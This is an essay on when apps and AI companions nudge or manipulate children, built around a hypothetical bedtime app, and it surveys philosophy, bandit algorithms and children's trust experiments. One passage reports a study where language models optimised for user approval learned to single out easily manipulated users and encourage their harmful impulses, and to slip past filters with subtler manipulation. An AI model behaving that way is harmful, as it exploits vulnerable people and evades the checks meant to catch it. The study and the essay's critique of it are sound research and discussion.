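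The streak is more interesting because all the facts are true. Mia did go to bed early twelve nights running, and the counter will go back to zero if she stays up late. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum considered similar messages that Uber sent to drivers who tried to log off, such as one saying they were $10 away from making $330. They concluded that Uber was exploiting the drivers' attachment to goals but not manipulating them, because it hid nothing. That seems too lenient for Mia's app. She has a streak to lose only because a designer decided that one late night should erase twelve early ones. The app could instead tell her that she had gone to bed early on twelve of the last thirteen nights, which would record the same achievement without the threat. If the designers prefer the streak because children hate losing one, they are drawing her attention to something they know matters much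 less than sleep.

Reminding Mia every two minutes puts pressure on her but does not trick her. She learns the time from the first reminder, and another after fifteen minutes might help if she has forgotten. She learns nothing new from the tenth, and if it works at all, it works because she is tired of being reminded. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that when someone wears down a person's resistance, that person may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. This would make nagging more like trickery, but pressure is a simpler explanation of the problem.

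The table also assumes that someone chose each message, which may not be true of an app that tests several messages and keeps whichever gets children to bed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several answers to the problem of algorithms without intentions. We could say that manipulation needs no intention, that software cannot manipulate, that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its designers are responsible because they did not take enough care. Klenk starts instead with the person being influenced. Othello's beliefs would be flawed in the same way even if Iago were a robot.

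The designers' lack of care seems the most useful thing to look at here. On Klenk's account, software that chooses messages purely for results manipulates Mia even when it sends the reminder of her own goal, because it would have sent the invented statement if that had worked better. This account correctly identifies the selection process as the problem, though it sounds harsh. The designers could avoid the problem by first removing every message that gives a child no good reason to act, then letting the software choose among the rest.

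### Bypassing a child's reasoning

The idea of bypassing reason is harder to apply to a child whose reasoning is still immature. If an older cousin tells a three-year-old that her chocolate egg will go bad unless he eats it tonight, he has clearly manipulated her, and her inability to check makes it worse. Yet if the standard is her own reasoning, one could argue that she has too little of it to bypass, so nobody can manipulate her in this way. If the standard is an adult's reasoning, almost everything that people say to small children bypasses reason, including a shout of "Hot!" beside an oven.

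A better standard is the best reasoning the child can manage now, with some help. An app bypasses Mia's reasoning if it influences her without engaging reasoning she could have done. At ten, she can understand that a late night will make the next day harder, so an app that relies on her guilt instead bypasses that reasoning. A three-year-old may not be able to follow that explanation but can understand that the day is over and everyone in the house is going to bed.

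Klenk supports such a standard because he thinks that what influencers owe people depends on what those people are like. A picture or a display of emotion can reveal a reason without a formal argument, if it helps someone to recognise a reason that really applies. A drawing of a yawning child at a school desk could reveal to a five-year-old much the same reason that a sentence would reveal to Mia. Klenk adds that his account explains why we expect adults to give children more reasons as they grow older. An app that used the same cartoon and the same cheerful command at five, ten and fifteen would become more manipulative each year.

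Some people would say that immature reasoning makes manipulation harmless. Gorin discusses a severely depressed patient whose doctor words the options so that she will make the decision she would endorse when well. Gorin thinks this is manipulation but that nothing about it is wrong, because the patient is not responding well enough to reasons and the doctor is steering her toward something she has good reason to do from her own point of view.

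Mia, a ten-year-old absorbed in a game at nine o'clock, may resemble this patient for a few minutes, but the patient had a settled view before she fell ill, and a young child may not have formed one yet. If Mia said at breakfast that she wanted to stop being tired at school, a nudge at bedtime helps her do what she decided when she was thinking clearly. If she has never cared about being tired, only Gorin's first reason applies to her, and her father can't claim to be acting on her judgement, though he may still have good grounds for sending her to bed.

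### Simplifying for a child

Adults constantly tell children things that are less accurate than what the adults themselves believe. A parent who says that germs in your mouth eat sugar and make holes in your teeth knowingly leaves out much of the chemistry. On a strict reading of Noggle's account, any such simplification could be a form of trickery, because it gives the child a less accurate belief than the speaker's own. Ordinary primary school teaching would then count as manipulation.

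A belief can be incomplete without being faulty. The test is whether the child would still have the same reason to act once she learned the rest. A girl who brushes her teeth because of a simple story about germs may later study tooth decay and learn that the story was roughly right and her reason was good. If her parents had instead told her that her teeth would fall out overnight, she would learn that the reason they gave her was false, and she might wonder what else they had made up.

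This test also works for messages about sleep. "Sleep helps you think at school" is a simplification that Mia can build on. "If you stay up, you'll fail your test" presents a possible outcome as certain in order to frighten her. Designers who write for children should be especially careful with words like "always" and "never", because people usually cut the qualifications first when they shorten a sentence.

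Choosing which facts to mention can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even accurate information can push people in one direction, as nutrition labels may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste. A message to a child always leaves most things out, so it should be judged by whether it omits something that would change her mind. An app might mislead her in this way if it praised early nights but never mentioned that Friday's bedtime was later.

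A parent who pretends that a spoonful of peas is an aeroplane doesn't trick a three-year-old who knows it is a spoon. The same may be true when a father makes a teddy bear yawn. The child can join in, refuse to play or make the bear wake up. When an AI companion says it is sleepy, the same reasoning applies only if the child knows the sleepiness is pretend.

### Whether someone has to frame the choice anyway

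Some defenders of nudges argue that arrangements like the dimming screen cannot be manipulative, because nobody can avoid influencing people in this way. Every choice has to be presented in some form, and any form will push people in some direction. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and has to put one figure first even if the patient hears both. Carolyn has to put something at eye level. They conclude that choosing the influence deliberately cannot be manipulative.

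The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people cannot avoid being subject to some non-rational influences, but that this does not by itself permit anyone to use such influences on purpose. It gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. One of them is a rival for the same job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that he will be late. Jones could not have avoided bumping into his rival at some point, but that does not excuse what he did.

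Jones wanted to harm his rival, while Carolyn wants children to eat well. This difference in aim does not support the argument, which was supposed to show that the influence is harmless because it is unavoidable, whatever the aim. If Carolyn needs good intentions to defend herself, she has given up that argument for a different one.

Gorin's example of a doctor and a 90-year-old patient makes the same point about words. The patient wants a treatment that the doctor considers futile and does not intend to provide. To avoid an argument, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, knowing that she would insist on it if told that 90% survive. He had to phrase the statistic somehow, and he said nothing false. But he chose the wording that would make her give up the treatment she wanted, and it is natural to say that he manipulated her.

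The argument does establish the more modest point that, if no arrangement is neutral, nobody can blame Carolyn merely for favouring some foods. Putting the carrots in front is at least as defensible as leaving their position to chance, and probably more so.

Even this modest conclusion applies to very little of what Mia's app does. Someone has to choose how bright her screen is at nine o'clock, just as someone has to decide where the food in a cafeteria goes. But no one has to count her early nights in a row, invent a statistic or give a piece of software a sad voice. A designer who relies on this argument should first show that leaving the feature out was impossible.

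### Whether a good aim changes anything

All seven messages aim at something good for Mia, and under some definitions that settles whether they are manipulative. The philosopher Anne Barnhill has defined manipulation as making people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals in ways that are typically or probably against their interests. Under that definition, an app that gets a tired child to bed may not be manipulating her, even if it uses an invented statistic.

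Most philosophers separate the question of what manipulation is from the question of when it is wrong. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, holds that we can answer the first before the second, and that a manipulative act might be good, such as manipulating your spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems to have acted rightly overall, but it still seems that he should have used an honest method if one would have worked. That is hard to explain if his good aim removed the objection to manipulating her altogether.

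Massimo Renzo's explanation is that Irving is still imposing an end on Tonya. Although the end is her own success, he has not treated her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Cohen rejects the view that something always counts against manipulation and denies that it is even typically bad, pointing out that people constantly use small non-rational influences to put each other at ease. A host who jokes to calm a shy guest has surely done nothing that needs an excuse.

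The better view is that a good aim can excuse manipulation but does not stop an influence from being manipulative. One AI companion might tell Mia "I'll be sad if you stay up" because its maker wants her to sleep, while another might say "I'll be sad if you go" because its maker earns money while she talks. Both use the same technique on the same child, and a definition of manipulation that covered only the second would hide this. It would also let companies clear themselves by claiming good aims, which parents cannot easily check.

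How far an aim excuses manipulation depends partly on why manipulation is wrong. Sunstein (2025) gives two reasons in *Evaluating Manipulation*. The Kantian reason is that manipulation denies people agency and insults their dignity. The welfare reason is that a manipulator displaces the choices of the person whose life is affected. Both reasons are usually weaker for a child than for an adult. Mia's father often knows better than she does what will be good for her tomorrow, and he is entitled to make some of her decisions.

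They do not disappear, however, and children have a further complaint that neither reason fully covers. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between two people. A child has to rely on the adults around her, and to a lesser extent on the devices they put in her bedroom, to tell her how things are. A trick that works because she trusts them uses up some of that trust, which their honest advice also depends on.

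A good aim therefore best excuses manipulation when the stakes are high and nothing honest will work in time. If a feverish four-year-old refuses her antibiotics, few people would criticise her father for using a harmless trick to get her to take them. Bedtime is rarely like that. The app can remind Mia of her goal, and if that fails, her father can come upstairs and tell her to turn the tablet off. An order may annoy her more than an invented statistic would, but she knows what he wants and who is asking, and she can argue with him.

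### Six pairs of examples from a patient-support chatbot

Designers need more practical guidance than five competing definitions. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) offers six principles for a chatbot that would support stroke survivors at home, each with one example of a nudge and one of manipulation. The table paraphrases these examples.

| Principle | Nudge | Manipulation |
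|---|---|---|
| Respecting autonomy | Asks whether the patient wants to do hand exercises now or later | Says recovery will fail unless the patient starts now |
| Transparency | Explains that the exercises are due under the rehabilitation plan | Tells the patient to do them now and gives no explanation |
| Truthfulness | Says that answering today's questionnaire will help to track recovery | Says that 90% of similar patients never skip their exercises |
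| Proportionality | Says that medication supports recovery | Says that medication guarantees there will never be another stroke |
| Considering vulnerabilities | Suggests a shorter session if the patient is tired | Says that skipping exercises means failing the family |
| Alignment with user goals | Mentions the patient's own goal of walking daily and asks about going now | Tells the patient to walk 10,000 steps a day and get going |

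Marsfeldt and colleagues, who are design researchers, legal scholars and a doctor, wrote these examples to help designers stay within European law. The examples are meant for adults, and the team did not test whether patients found one column more manipulative than the other. Not all the pairs fit children equally well.

The pairs on truthfulness, proportionality and vulnerabilities apply to children almost unchanged. The claim that 90% of patients never skip is invented, like the statement about sleeping children, and Marsfeldt and colleagues list it as an example of fabricated social proof. A promise that medicine will prevent every future stroke is an exaggeration, like telling Mia that one late night will make her fail a test. Telling a patient that he is failing his family plays on guilt, as the sad companion does. If anything, the pair on vulnerabilities applies more strongly to a child,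 who depends on her family and has less experience of people who use guilt to get their way.

Respect for autonomy applies only partly to children. An adult patient may put off hand exercises until tomorrow, but a parent can reasonably decide that a child will brush her teeth tonight. Asking her whether she would like to brush now or later would then be misleading, unless "later" means later that night, such as after a story. Letting her choose between two toothbrushes would be more honest than pretending she can choose whether to brush. Threatening her would be no more acceptable than threatening an adult.

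The transparency pair is the least convincing of the six, even for adults. "You should do your exercises now" is abrupt, but it isn't obviously manipulative, because the patient can see exactly what the chatbot is trying to get him to do. Parents routinely say "Bed, now" without manipulating their children. But an app should tell a child who an instruction comes from. If it says "Your dad has set bedtime for nine", Mia knows whose rule it is and whom to ask about changing it, while "It's time for bed" could make her father's decision look like a fact about the world.

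The pair on user goals needs the most change. The stroke survivor chose to walk every day, whereas Mia's father chose nine o'clock, and many young children have no health goals until an adult suggests some. An app may pass on a parent's goal as long as it says the goal is the parent's. It should not tell Mia "you set a goal" if all she did was tap "OK" on a screen her father had already filled in. At ten, she may soon outgrow even a goal she did choose, so a companion that still quotes in March what she said in September may be holding her to a view she no longer has.

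## Personalised nudging and a child's developing autonomy

With a personalised nudge, software selects and adjusts the prompt for one person using data about that person. For example, an app might try several bedtime messages on Mia and keep whichever works. Carolyn can't do this in her cafeteria, where she arranges the food once and every child walks past the same carrots. Yeung (2017) called these personalised nudges "hypernudges", and contrasted the fixed nudge of putting salad in front of lasagne with data-driven nudges, which are "networked, continuously updated, dynamic and pervasive".

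In *Personalized nudging*, the economist Stuart Mills distinguishes what a nudge steers someone towards from how it steers them. For Mia, software could personalise the goal, by suggesting an earlier bedtime before a school trip, or the method, by picking the message most likely to influence her. Any attentive parent does the first when they adjust a bedtime to their child. Choosing the message by its effect is more troubling, because the record that shows what helps Mia also shows which kinds of pressure she gives in to.

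### How the software chooses

A research app called Oralytics, which encourages people to brush their teeth, already works in this way. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out the plan for its first trial, with about 72 people over 70 days. The steps are simple:

1. A toothbrush with sensors records how long each person brushes and for how much of that time they press too hard.
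2. The software predicts how well the person will brush with a message and without one.
3. An hour before the usual brushing time, it sends a message or stays silent. It favours the option with the better prediction but sometimes tries the other in order to learn more.
4. It measures the brushing that follows.
5. It updates its predictions and repeats the process.

Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning, because the software learns to repeat whatever earns a high score, known as the reward. Oralytics uses a simple form called a bandit, after the gambler's problem of finding which slot machine pays best without wasting too many coins on the others. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) explains that more elaborate forms also account for how today's message will change the person's response to later ones.

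A language model can also write the messages. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 233 university students in Beijing. Each week an AI agent read a student's electricity and hot-water records, profile and earlier comments, then suggested a small change and described it in a familiar scene, such as the student's usual shower. Students who received these messages used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room each day than those who received only a text report of their usage.

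That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, since the other students got no suggestions and a good generic tip might have worked just as well. The participants were also adults who had consented in writing, and a researcher read every suggestion before it went out. A company whose AI companion talks to thousands of children each evening could not read everything in advance.

Personalised messages also encourage people to supply more data. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 54 young adults to write a short reflection each day for four weeks and rate the exercise message they got back. Participants rated messages from language models about 3.8 out of 5 and fixed templates about 2.7. In interviews, they said they wanted replies to reflect what they had written, and that they had told the app things they would not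 normally tell other people, including the death of a relative. A child who gets better answers from a companion by confiding in it has a good reason to confide more.

### Three messages for Mia

Suppose Mia's app can send three messages, with invented figures for how well each works. A neutral reminder gets her to bed by nine on 40% of nights, a reason ("You'll be less tired at school tomorrow") on 45%, and "I'll be sad if you stay up" on 55%. The app earns a point whenever the tablet is off by nine.

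At first the app tries all three messages. As the results come in, it sends the sad one more and more often, until it hardly uses the others. Nobody chose to favour the sad message. A writer supplied three lines, an engineer set early bedtimes as the goal, and Mia's father switched the app on. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, observe that an algorithm with an objective increasingly takes the role once held by a human choice architect.

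The designers could make pressure count against a message by subtracting a penalty from its score:

score = share of nights in bed by nine − penalty for pressure

Only the sad message carries the penalty.

| Message | No penalty | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reminder | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reason | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| "I'll be sad if you stay up" | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

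The reason beats the sad message once the penalty exceeds 0.10, because 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. Above 0.15, even the neutral reminder beats the sad message. Setting the penalty at 0.10 means judging that sparing Mia a hundred evenings of guilt is worth ten late nights. Bedtime data cannot show whether that trade is right, so someone has to decide, and writing down the number would at least let parents see what the company chose.

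Oralytics has a similar term in its reward, R = Q − C, where Q measures brushing quality and C is a penalty for messaging someone who has received too many messages lately. For people who already brush well, the penalty begins when they have recently received a message on about half of the possible occasions; for everyone else, it begins at about 80%. But Trella and colleagues added it because people who find messages annoying stop responding to them, and the team still judges the algorithm only by brushing. A penalty added for that reason might not discourage guilt, which could go on working for years. A penalty for pressure would have to be there for Mia's sake, even if it never led to one more on-time bedtime.

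A fixed penalty also gives the least protection to the children who need it most. Imagine a lonelier boy who goes to bed on 75% of nights when the companion says it will be sad, and on 45% when it gives a reason. With a penalty of 0.12, the sad message still scores higher, at 0.63, so the app would keep making him feel guilty even though it would give Mia reasons.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify them and encourage their harmful impulses, while behaving well with everyone else. The simulated users were also language models, and the team set some of them up to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show how often real products do this. But it is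 a reason to distrust a company that has tested its app on typical children and found nothing wrong.

Removing the sad message is therefore safer than penalising it. This is easy if a person wrote all three messages, but a language model writes new ones, so there is no list to delete from and the company may have to use another model to screen them. Williams and colleagues filtered training conversations this way. It helped in some settings, but in others the trained models learned subtler manipulation. For example, a filter that caught "I'll be sad" might miss "That's okay, I'll just wait here by myself."

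The app could not learn much of this from Mia's bedtimes alone. After twenty nights with each message, the expected totals would be eight, nine and eleven early bedtimes, and chance could easily reverse the order. The app would need nearly 400 nights of each message to distinguish a 45% rate of early bedtimes from a 55% rate with the usual statistical confidence. A real app would probably pool results from many children, as Oralytics does with its users. Much of the apparent personalisation would then be based on other children's results, and the app might pressure Mia because pressure had worked on them.

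What an app measures also matters. Mia's app records that her tablet is dark, which doesn't mean she is asleep. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that adaptive health apps often reward a short-term behaviour, and that whether this improves lasting health is a separate question. Hofer and colleagues instead rewarded their bandit algorithms for helpfulness ratings, and participants rated warnings about the consequences of inactivity lowest. An app that learned from ratings might drop its warnings. It might also keep the sad companion if Mia gave it five stars for seeming to miss her.

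### Values that form in childhood

So far the harm to Mia is one guilty evening at a time. Two philosophers at Stellenbosch University, Smith and de Villiers-Botha, in *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone* (2021), are more concerned with what such influence does to the adult she will become. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A decision is autonomous only if the values, desires and emotions behind it developed relatively free from illegitimate interference.
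2. People form much of this foundation in childhood.
3. Personalised nudging can interfere while they are forming it.
4. Such interference is legitimate only if it has a good justification and comes from someone with the standing to interfere.
5. Most personalised nudging of children does not meet these conditions.
6. So the law should prohibit most of it.

Smith and de Villiers-Botha begin their argument with a historical account of autonomy, which they base on the work of the philosopher John Christman. A woman whose parents raised her from infancy in an isolated cult may endorse its teachings as an adult without anyone forcing her to. But she has never come across another way of living, so the choice hardly seems to be her own. Smith and de Villiers-Botha call the period in which someone's values form the exploration phase of a decision, and the moment of choosing the application phase.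 The two can be decades apart. A girl who stops wanting meat after visiting an abattoir may still be acting on that visit when she orders dinner at forty.

Children are still exploring almost everything. Smith and de Villiers-Botha say that the same harm can do more damage to a child than to an adult. Starvation, for example, causes pain and exhaustion at any age, but in children it also impedes development. Children are also less able to foresee harm or escape it.

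The claim that personalised nudges interfere with this process needs the most support. Smith and de Villiers-Botha point out that children are more impressionable than adults and disclose more about themselves. One of their examples is Hello Barbie, a talking doll introduced in 2015 and since discontinued. The doll asked children which shop in a pretend town a member of their family would like to run. If a child said her father would choose the pet shop, the doll asked which animals he liked best.

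They also describe a campaign by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to discourage young people in Trinidad and Tobago from voting in 2010, though they concede that its effect may be difficult to determine. Such cases show that companies try to influence young people, but they include no follow-up of children into adulthood to see whether their values changed.

Even so, the premise is plausible for some nudges. If the companion says "I'll be sad" every evening for a year, Mia gets a lot of practice in giving way to a friend who makes her responsible for its feelings, and she may carry that habit into other friendships. If it said "You'll be less tired at school tomorrow" instead, she would get practice in thinking ahead.

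Smith and de Villiers-Botha reserve the term "undue influence" for manipulation and coercion. They describe hypernudging as deceptive and as an attempt to bypass reason, so they would probably apply the term to the sad message but not to a good reason, even if software chose both from the same data. Their argument is much stronger against personalised manipulation than against personalisation itself.

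### Who may interfere

Smith and de Villiers-Botha do not want to forbid every personalised nudge. They think that one aimed at a child's own good can be legitimate if:

- the child really benefits
- the party responsible has a mandate and is accountable
- the benefit outweighs the cost to her autonomy

A mandate is a socially recognised role that entitles someone to interfere for a child's good. Parents have one, and teachers do too, to some extent. To be accountable, they must be able to give reasons for what they did and answer for the consequences.

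The most difficult case Smith and de Villiers-Botha discuss is a child whose online behaviour suggests depression. A personalised nudge might encourage her to talk to her parents or seek help elsewhere. They agree that this would benefit her, but deny that a private company may do it on its own authority. Society has not given the company the job of looking after her, and nobody can properly hold it to account if it does the job badly. They leave open whether the company should have to pass the information to a suitable authority.

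A passer-by who sees a child step in front of a car can grab her arm without a mandate. That takes a second and requires no knowledge of her family, whereas a company that detects signs of depression does not know why the child is unhappy. If she is afraid of her father, well-timed messages urging her to talk to her parents could make things much worse, and the company would not be there to see it.

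The mandate condition is a good reason for the company not to steer her, but it would not justify saying nothing. The company could show all its users the same plain list of people to contact, and give emergency details to any child who mentions suicide. It would then be offering her help without searching her history for the approach she was least likely to resist.

The conditions also help us judge Mia's messages. Sleep is a real benefit, her father has the authority to set her bedtime, and giving her a reason limits her autonomy very little. The sad message fails when we compare it with giving a reason. A reason gets her to bed on 45 nights in a hundred, and guilt raises that to 55, but her bedtime is rarely an urgent matter.

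### Upbringing, health and the babysitter

Parents routinely shape their children's values, for example by choosing their school and bedtime stories, and they know which tone of voice works on which child. If influence in childhood were enough to undermine autonomy, no one would be autonomous. Smith and de Villiers-Botha avoid this result by requiring only relative freedom from *illegitimate* interference. The historical account then explains only why early influence matters, and the conditions about benefit and mandate must determine whether it is wrong.

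The woman in the cult never met the outside influences that Hohl requires parents to allow. Mia's father may know exactly how to persuade her, but she can see him doing it, and she has a grandmother, teachers and friends who want other things for her. A bedtime app alone cannot isolate her from these people. An assistant that picks her stories, answers her questions and comments on her meals could come closer to doing so, particularly if it tailored what it said to her on every subject and no adult heard it.

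Personalisation also makes it harder for other people to object. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that if some people see a warning about sugar and others don't, they have no shared experience on which to base a public argument. Carolyn's critics can look at her counter, but two parents who compared what Mia's app sends their children might find the messages so different that neither would suspect a policy behind them.

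Smith and de Villiers-Botha also consider Mills's more hopeful view that personalised nudges could greatly improve people's behaviour around health and money. They reply that children need stricter protection even if adults do not. This does not reduce the benefits, which their own conditions require us to count. For example, a uniform nine o'clock bedtime reminder is no use to a child who is already asleep and too late for one who has to get up at five, but a personalised reminder could reach each of them at a suitable time.

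Personalisation might respect a child's own aims better than a uniform rule. *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* (2025) considers whether AI could identify people's preferences and help them reach their own goals. An app might learn that Mia loves her Thursday swimming lesson and mention it on Wednesday night. The paper also considers matching the technique to each person's susceptibility, which is how Mia's app came to send the sad message. Smith and de Villiers-Botha favour a "clean data slate", a ban on storing any data about children up to a certain age. The ban would prevent both the swimming reminder and the sad message, although they accept that some children benefit from having their data stored.

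Mia's father might argue that he has a mandate and has only passed the task on, as he would to a babysitter. That seems fair for a reminder he has read and approved, but he can hardly delegate a choice of methods he never sees.

### Auditing the system around the child

*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, by the philosopher Marianna Ganapini and the AI ethicist Enrico Panai, does not treat personalised nudging as good or bad in itself. Its concern is that such nudging makes other risks worse. In its analysis of social media, it lists these risk factors:

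- complex software that keeps changing in ways that are hard to foresee
- an open environment, in which many people and programs produce content
- slow detection of problems, because each user sees something different
- users who may not understand what they are seeing
- users who find it hard to make their own decisions or control themselves

Ganapini's summary of the framework adds that several low risks can combine into a high one. In Mia's app, for example, a friendly voice, a ten-year-old user, an automatic selector and a father who sees only the bedtimes each pose fairly little risk alone, but together they can produce a system that learns how to make a child feel guilty and reports a success to her father.

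The framework gives an auditor twenty groups of questions, and several would help here. The auditor would ask whether the company keeps a catalogue of approved nudges or lets the software invent them, whether anyone approves machine-written messages before they reach a child, and whether the screen shows when a nudge is in progress. Another question is whether long-term use could weaken a child's ability to make decisions, which is close to Smith and de Villiers-Botha's worry. The answers to others, such as how often the ethics committee meets or when the company adopted its ethical code, would not show whether the app makes children miserable.

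Ganapini and Panai admit that they had not tested their framework in practice, that their definitions may look arbitrary, and that they offer no method for scoring companies. They also wrote it for social media and video games. Its stated goal is to keep the use of nudges morally neutral, which doesn't suit a health app that exists to change what a child does. An auditor of Mia's app would do better to start with the children it influences most and read what it sends them, because a case like the lonely boy's wouldn't show up in the averages.

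### Boosts and questions

A well-audited nudge may still leave a child as dependent on prompting as before. A boost builds a person's skill in making decisions instead of steering the decision. Krpan and Urbaník (2021), in *From libertarian paternalism to liberalism*, explain that some critics prefer boosts because nudges interfere with people's choices, often without showing how they work, and are designed as if everyone should want the same thing. Krpan and Urbaník propose that people should choose which behaviour to change and which technology to use, after reading a summary of how the technology works and how good the evidence for it is.

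A boost for Mia might begin with a two-week diary of when she went to bed and how she felt at school. Then she looks through it with her father, chooses a good place to stop playing, such as the end of a level, and sets her own alarm. If this works, she can stop using the app and try the same method on her homework.

This takes more effort than a nudge and depends on Mia caring about the result. Most five-year-olds can't do it, and even at ten, Mia will probably need the reminder as well for a while.

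Koralus suggests that AI systems should ask questions, much as a philosophy tutor does. A good tutor makes sure students consider the important questions but doesn't need them to agree with the tutor's answers. The aim is a judgement the person would keep after thinking about those questions, which Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium". In one example, a hurried customer would normally order fish and vegetables, and would choose the same after careful thought. But a banner showing the most popular dishes makes the customer afraid of missing out, so they order something else.

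For Mia, a useful question might be "What do you want to have energy for tomorrow?" But Koralus warns that phrasing something as a question doesn't make it honest. An app could also ask, "Do you want me to be lonely tonight?" One way to tell an honest question from a dishonest one is to see how the app responds when Mia gives an unwelcome answer. If it keeps asking when she thinks she should go to bed until she says nine, it is nagging her.

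Question-asking also requires at least as much personal data as nudging. Koralus, who is writing about adults, wants these systems to be highly personalised, private enough to protect freedom of thought, and controlled by their users. But a ten-year-old usually doesn't control the tablet or the account, and if her father can read every answer, she may learn to write the ones he likes.

Software could also show the child what it has learned about her. Some participants in the study by Hofer and colleagues enjoyed learning which kinds of message suited them, and one thought that people who chose their own messages would stick to a single type. Mia's app could show her the message "You find it easier to stop at the end of a level than partway through" and let her work out what to do about it. With the sad companion, only the company learns this kind of information.

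## What experiments show about children's trust in machines

The success rates for Mia's three bedtime messages were only an illustration. Researchers have run experiments on how machines influence children, mostly using questions about lines, rain or geometry, and they often describe the results as findings about trust. Trust can mean at least three things here. Mia could believe the app when it says that sleep will help her at school, she could like the companion and feel close to it, or she could do what it tells her. She might believe what it says about sleep and still stay up, or she might dislike the companion and go to bed just to make it stop talking.

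### Three robots and an eye test

The best-known experiment, reported in *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), adapted a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. A participant looks at a line and says which of three others has the same length. The answer is obvious, but several other people answer first, and on most rounds the experimenter has told them all to name the same wrong line. Asch's participants, male college students, went along with the group on 32% of those rounds.

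Vollmer and colleagues replaced the group with three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall. The experimenter called them Snap, Crackle and Pop and made eye contact with each, as if they were people. The robots blinked, fidgeted and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. In 12 of the 18 rounds, they all gave the same wrong answer.

The team first tested 60 adults, in three groups of 20. Adults made more mistakes when three people gave wrong answers than when they did the task alone, but the robots had no detectable effect on them. The team then told 43 children aged seven to nine, at a primary school in Plymouth, England, that they were taking an eye test. Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* reports that the 21 children who took it alone were right 87% of the time, and the 22 who sat with the robots were right 75% of the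 time. When the robots and a child were both wrong, the child named the same line as the robots in 74% of cases. There were only two wrong lines, so guessing between them would have matched the robots about 50% of the time. The children did no worse than usual when the robots were right, which suggests that the robots were not just a distraction.

The children still answered correctly 75% of the time, so they ignored the robots on most rounds. The drop from 87% amounts to one or two extra mistakes in twelve. Smithsonian Magazine quotes one of the researchers, Tony Belpaeme, as saying that the children "just followed the robots", which overstates the result.

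The experiment also can't show whether robots influence children more than people do, because no child took the test alongside other children. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes a version by Walker and Andrade in which 85% of children aged three to five and 42% of those aged six to eight deferred to three classmates. In Plymouth, fewer than a fifth of the children's answers matched the robots' wrong ones. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments may have counted conformity differently, but it gives no reason to think robots are more persuasive than classmates.

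Vollmer and colleagues also consider whether the children were really deferring to the adult who had introduced the robots. They answer that the robots would still be exerting peer pressure, and that someone will usually own a robot anyway. This possibility matters more for a bedtime app, because Mia knows her father installed it and may be obeying him when she follows it.

Later experiments have made the contrast between children and adults less sharp. In 2022, Qin and colleagues found that adults conformed even to a single robot, according to *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023). Elson and colleagues showed seven robots to 119 people aged 19 to 24 in a simulated video call, and just under half of them conformed. In another experiment, participants playing a game with no right answer often followed a group of small robots, but stopped once the robots lost credibility.

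### Asking a voice assistant why it rains

Unlike the children in Plymouth, who could see the right answer for themselves, children who ask a machine about sleep or germs usually have to decide whether to take its word. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of choice in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, interviewing 310 American children aged four to six by video call.

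In the first experiment, 143 children chose between a voice assistant and "a child like you". In the second, another 167 chose between a voice assistant and a teacher from their school. The assistant was Alexa, Siri or Google Home, whichever the child knew best. For each of five science questions, the children first said which source they would rather ask. The experimenter then read out an informative explanation from one source and a circular one from the other. When the question was why it rains, the informative explanation was that the clouds fill with water and get too heavy, and the circular one was "It rains because water falls from the sky and gets us wet." Half of the children always heard the informative explanation from the assistant, and half always heard it from the person.

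In both experiments, most children preferred the assistant, before and after they heard the explanations. Whether the quality of the explanation mattered depended on who the alternative was:

- **Assistant or another child:** Quality made no detectable difference to how many children favoured the assistant's explanations. The children who favoured the other child's explanations were more likely to do so when those were the informative ones.
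- **Assistant or teacher:** Over the five questions, children were more likely to favour either source when it gave the informative explanations. At the end, they judged the assistant better at answering science questions if its explanations had been informative, but were evenly split if the teacher's had been.

Haber and colleagues conclude that children "seem to ignore explanation quality" when a voice assistant is speaking, but the second experiment only partly supports this. The best evidence for their conclusion comes from the children's separate ratings of each source. Children tended to call the assistant good at explaining even when all its explanations were circular, but were evenly split about a teacher who gave the same explanations.

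A health app could easily give a circular explanation, such as "You need sleep because your body needs to rest." If Mia were five, she might accept this from a familiar voice, although it gives her no new reason to sleep.

The children compared a product they knew with a picture of a teacher or child they didn't know. A five-year-old who picks Alexa over a picture might still believe her own teacher over Alexa. After hearing the explanations, the children also had to say whose they *liked*, which they could do without deciding whose was true. Their reasons were also mixed. One child said of the assistant, "She's more smarter than five billion teachers", while another said, "Because my teacher loves me so much."

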